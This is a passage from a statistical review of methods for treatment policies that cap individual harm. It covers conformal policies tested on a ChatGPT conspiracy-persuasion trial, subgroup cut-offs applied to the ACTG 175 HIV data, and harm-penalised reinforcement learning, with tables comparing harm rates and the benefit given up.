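Jin and Egami also extend the method to records in which doctors or patients chose the treatment. The guarantee then holds only approximately, in large samples, and requires an accurate model of either the outcomes or who gets treatment. In simulations designed to make both models wrong, the method sometimes moderately exceeded the cap.

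In the simulated coin-toss trials, the method kept the share of people harmed within a 10% cap and came close to the best possible average outcome. Li and colleagues' method harmed far more people than the cap allowed. But Jin and Egami gave the simulated people the most harmful combination of outcomes consistent with the survival rates, which violates Li and colleagues' assumption. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when that assumption fails, but doesn't measure how often it fails.

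### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami test their method on a real experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how strongly they believed it. Some then had a conversation with ChatGPT meant to talk them out of it, while others had a neutral one. The original study found that the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average and that the effect lasted at least two months.

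Jin and Egami worried that the effect would vary, because people believe different theories for different reasons and the chatbot's replies are unpredictable. They counted a belief rating below 50 after the conversation as a good outcome and set the cap on harm at 2.5%. By this measure, a person is harmed if their rating would be below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. The results are for 667 participants set aside for testing.

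| Policy | People treated | Belief below 50 afterwards | Highest harm rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Conformal, treating as many as possible | 615 | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| Conformal, best average outcome | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Treat everybody | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |

Treating everyone raises the share with a good outcome by 17.4 percentage points. The conformal policy with the best average outcome gives up 2 of those points, or about 11% of the benefit, and lowers the highest possible harm rate by 1.4 points. Even if all of that harm is real, the trade-off is worthwhile only to someone who thinks harming a person is at least 2.4 times as bad as failing to help one.

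The figures are also imprecise. Jin and Egami say that treating everybody violates the cap, but the 3.9% estimate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the true ceiling could be below 2.5%. The estimated loss of benefit depends on only 62 people whom the policy left out.

The policy mainly offered the persuasive conversation to people with firm beliefs. That makes sense, because hardly any of them would have dropped below 50 after a neutral chat, so the persuasive conversation could have turned few good outcomes into bad ones. People's familiarity with AI and trust in it made little difference to who was offered the conversation.

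### A limit that no cut-off could meet

*Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (Xi, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports a much more discouraging result. The tutorial recommends first testing whether a treatment's effect varies between patients. If it does, the analyst estimates τ(x) and treats everyone whose estimate is above a cut-off chosen to keep harm among treated patients below 10%. No cut-off met this limit in any of the simulated trials. Even when the effect varied strongly, the harm rate at the best cut-off was around 40%.

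The same thing happened with real data from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs. Xi and colleagues compared zidovudine alone with drug combinations in 1,578 patients, and defined a good outcome as having no clinical event within 96 weeks. The estimated harm rate was between 32% and 34% at every cut-off. The test had given good evidence that the effect varied, but the model could barely identify who would benefit most, and treating nearly everyone gave the best average outcome.

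However, Xi and colleagues define harm differently, as treating a patient when the average effect for people like them is no better than a chosen margin, which was zero in the HIV trial. This is close to Sarvet and Stensrud's interventionist harm, but it also includes treatments with no average effect. With a margin of zero, a drug that helped every group a little would have a harm rate of zero.

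Xi and colleagues counted a patient as harmed if the patient's doubly robust score was at or below the margin. As the earlier coin-toss example showed, we can learn very little about one patient from such a score.

With a yes/no outcome and a margin of zero, the negative scores belong to treated patients with bad outcomes and untreated patients with good ones. These are the same people whom Jin and Egami would flag if they skipped step 2. In a coin-toss trial, half of the patients get each option, so the share with negative scores is

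(1 − μ₁)/2 + μ₀/2 = (1 − average effect)/2

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the rates of good outcomes with and without treatment. To bring this down to 10%, the treatment would need to raise the rate of good outcomes by 80 percentage points. Treatment 1 in Richens and colleagues' example raises survival by 30 points and harms nobody, but it would have an apparent harm rate of 35%.

Xi and colleagues attribute the failure to the data and the strictness of the limit, not to the algorithm. Their stand-in for harm is a better explanation, since hardly any real treatment could meet a 10% limit measured this way. Their result is therefore poor evidence that harm limits are impractical, and it provides no estimate of how much benefit would be lost under a workable limit.

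### Decisions made in stages

Treating a chronic disease involves a series of decisions, each of which can affect the patient's later condition. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with four imaginary patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half the cases. Surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

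The method finds such policies by first estimating the chance that each action leaves a patient worse off than a reference action. It multiplies this chance by a penalty β and subtracts the result from the patient's outcome. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total score over time. The analyst must assume a correlation, ρ, between a patient's outcomes under different actions to estimate the chance of harm.

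The main application is to HIV treatment over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. The 8,916 patients in the data set are synthetic, although the paper calls the data set real-world.

| Policy | Assumed correlation | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past treatment | – | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| No penalty for harm | – | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| β = 3 | 0 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| β = 3 | 1 | 5.70 | 13.0% |
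| β = 7 | 0 | 5.10 | 6.5% |
| β = 7 | 0.5 | 4.90 | 6.5% |

Across all the penalties and correlations tested, the harm-averse policies reduced the average outcome by 6% to 19% and the harm rate by 51% to 76%. The loss in average outcome was 13% to 43% of the available improvement over past treatment.

These harm rates need particular caution. Under the paper's formula, a policy's harm rate depends on the assumed correlation, yet the paper reports the same 26.8% for the policy without a penalty at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The results therefore can't show how much the assumed correlation affects the harm rate.

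The method also counts only immediate harm. It classes a drug as harmful if it makes a patient feel worse this month but much better next year, and misses the later harm from a drug that does the reverse. The algorithm includes later outcomes when it adds up the benefits, but not when it checks for harm.

### Comparing the costs

| Study | Data | Change in harm | Benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
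| Ben-Michael and colleagues, treating nobody instead of using equal weights | real patients, not randomised | from at most 6% to none | about 1 point of survival at most |
| Jin and Egami, cap of 2.5% | real trial | from at most 3.9% to at most 2.5% | 2 points out of 17.4 |
| *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* | synthetic patients | from 26.8% to between 6.5% and 13.0%, given an assumed correlation | 6% to 19% of the average outcome |
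| Xi and colleagues, limit of 10% | real trial and simulations | no cut-off met the limit | unknown |

The two losses estimated from real data are small, which supports the view that limiting harm can sacrifice little benefit. But they are small for reasons specific to each study. Catheters did little good on average even among the patients selected for them, and the cap on persuasive conversations still let more than 90% of people have one. Both studies also measure harm by its highest possible value. The true harm rate could be zero in either, in which case the limit reduced the benefit without preventing any harm.

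Much more benefit can be lost when a treatment has a large average benefit and many people would do well without it. Suppose only one drug is available, either treatment 1 or treatment 2, and a planner who doesn't know which it is caps the share of patients it could harm at 10%. As far as the planner knows, the drug could harm up to 20% of patients, so the planner can treat only half of them, and overall survival falls from 80% to 65%. The cap prevents five deaths caused by the drug per hundred patients if it is treatment 2, and none if it is treatment 1.
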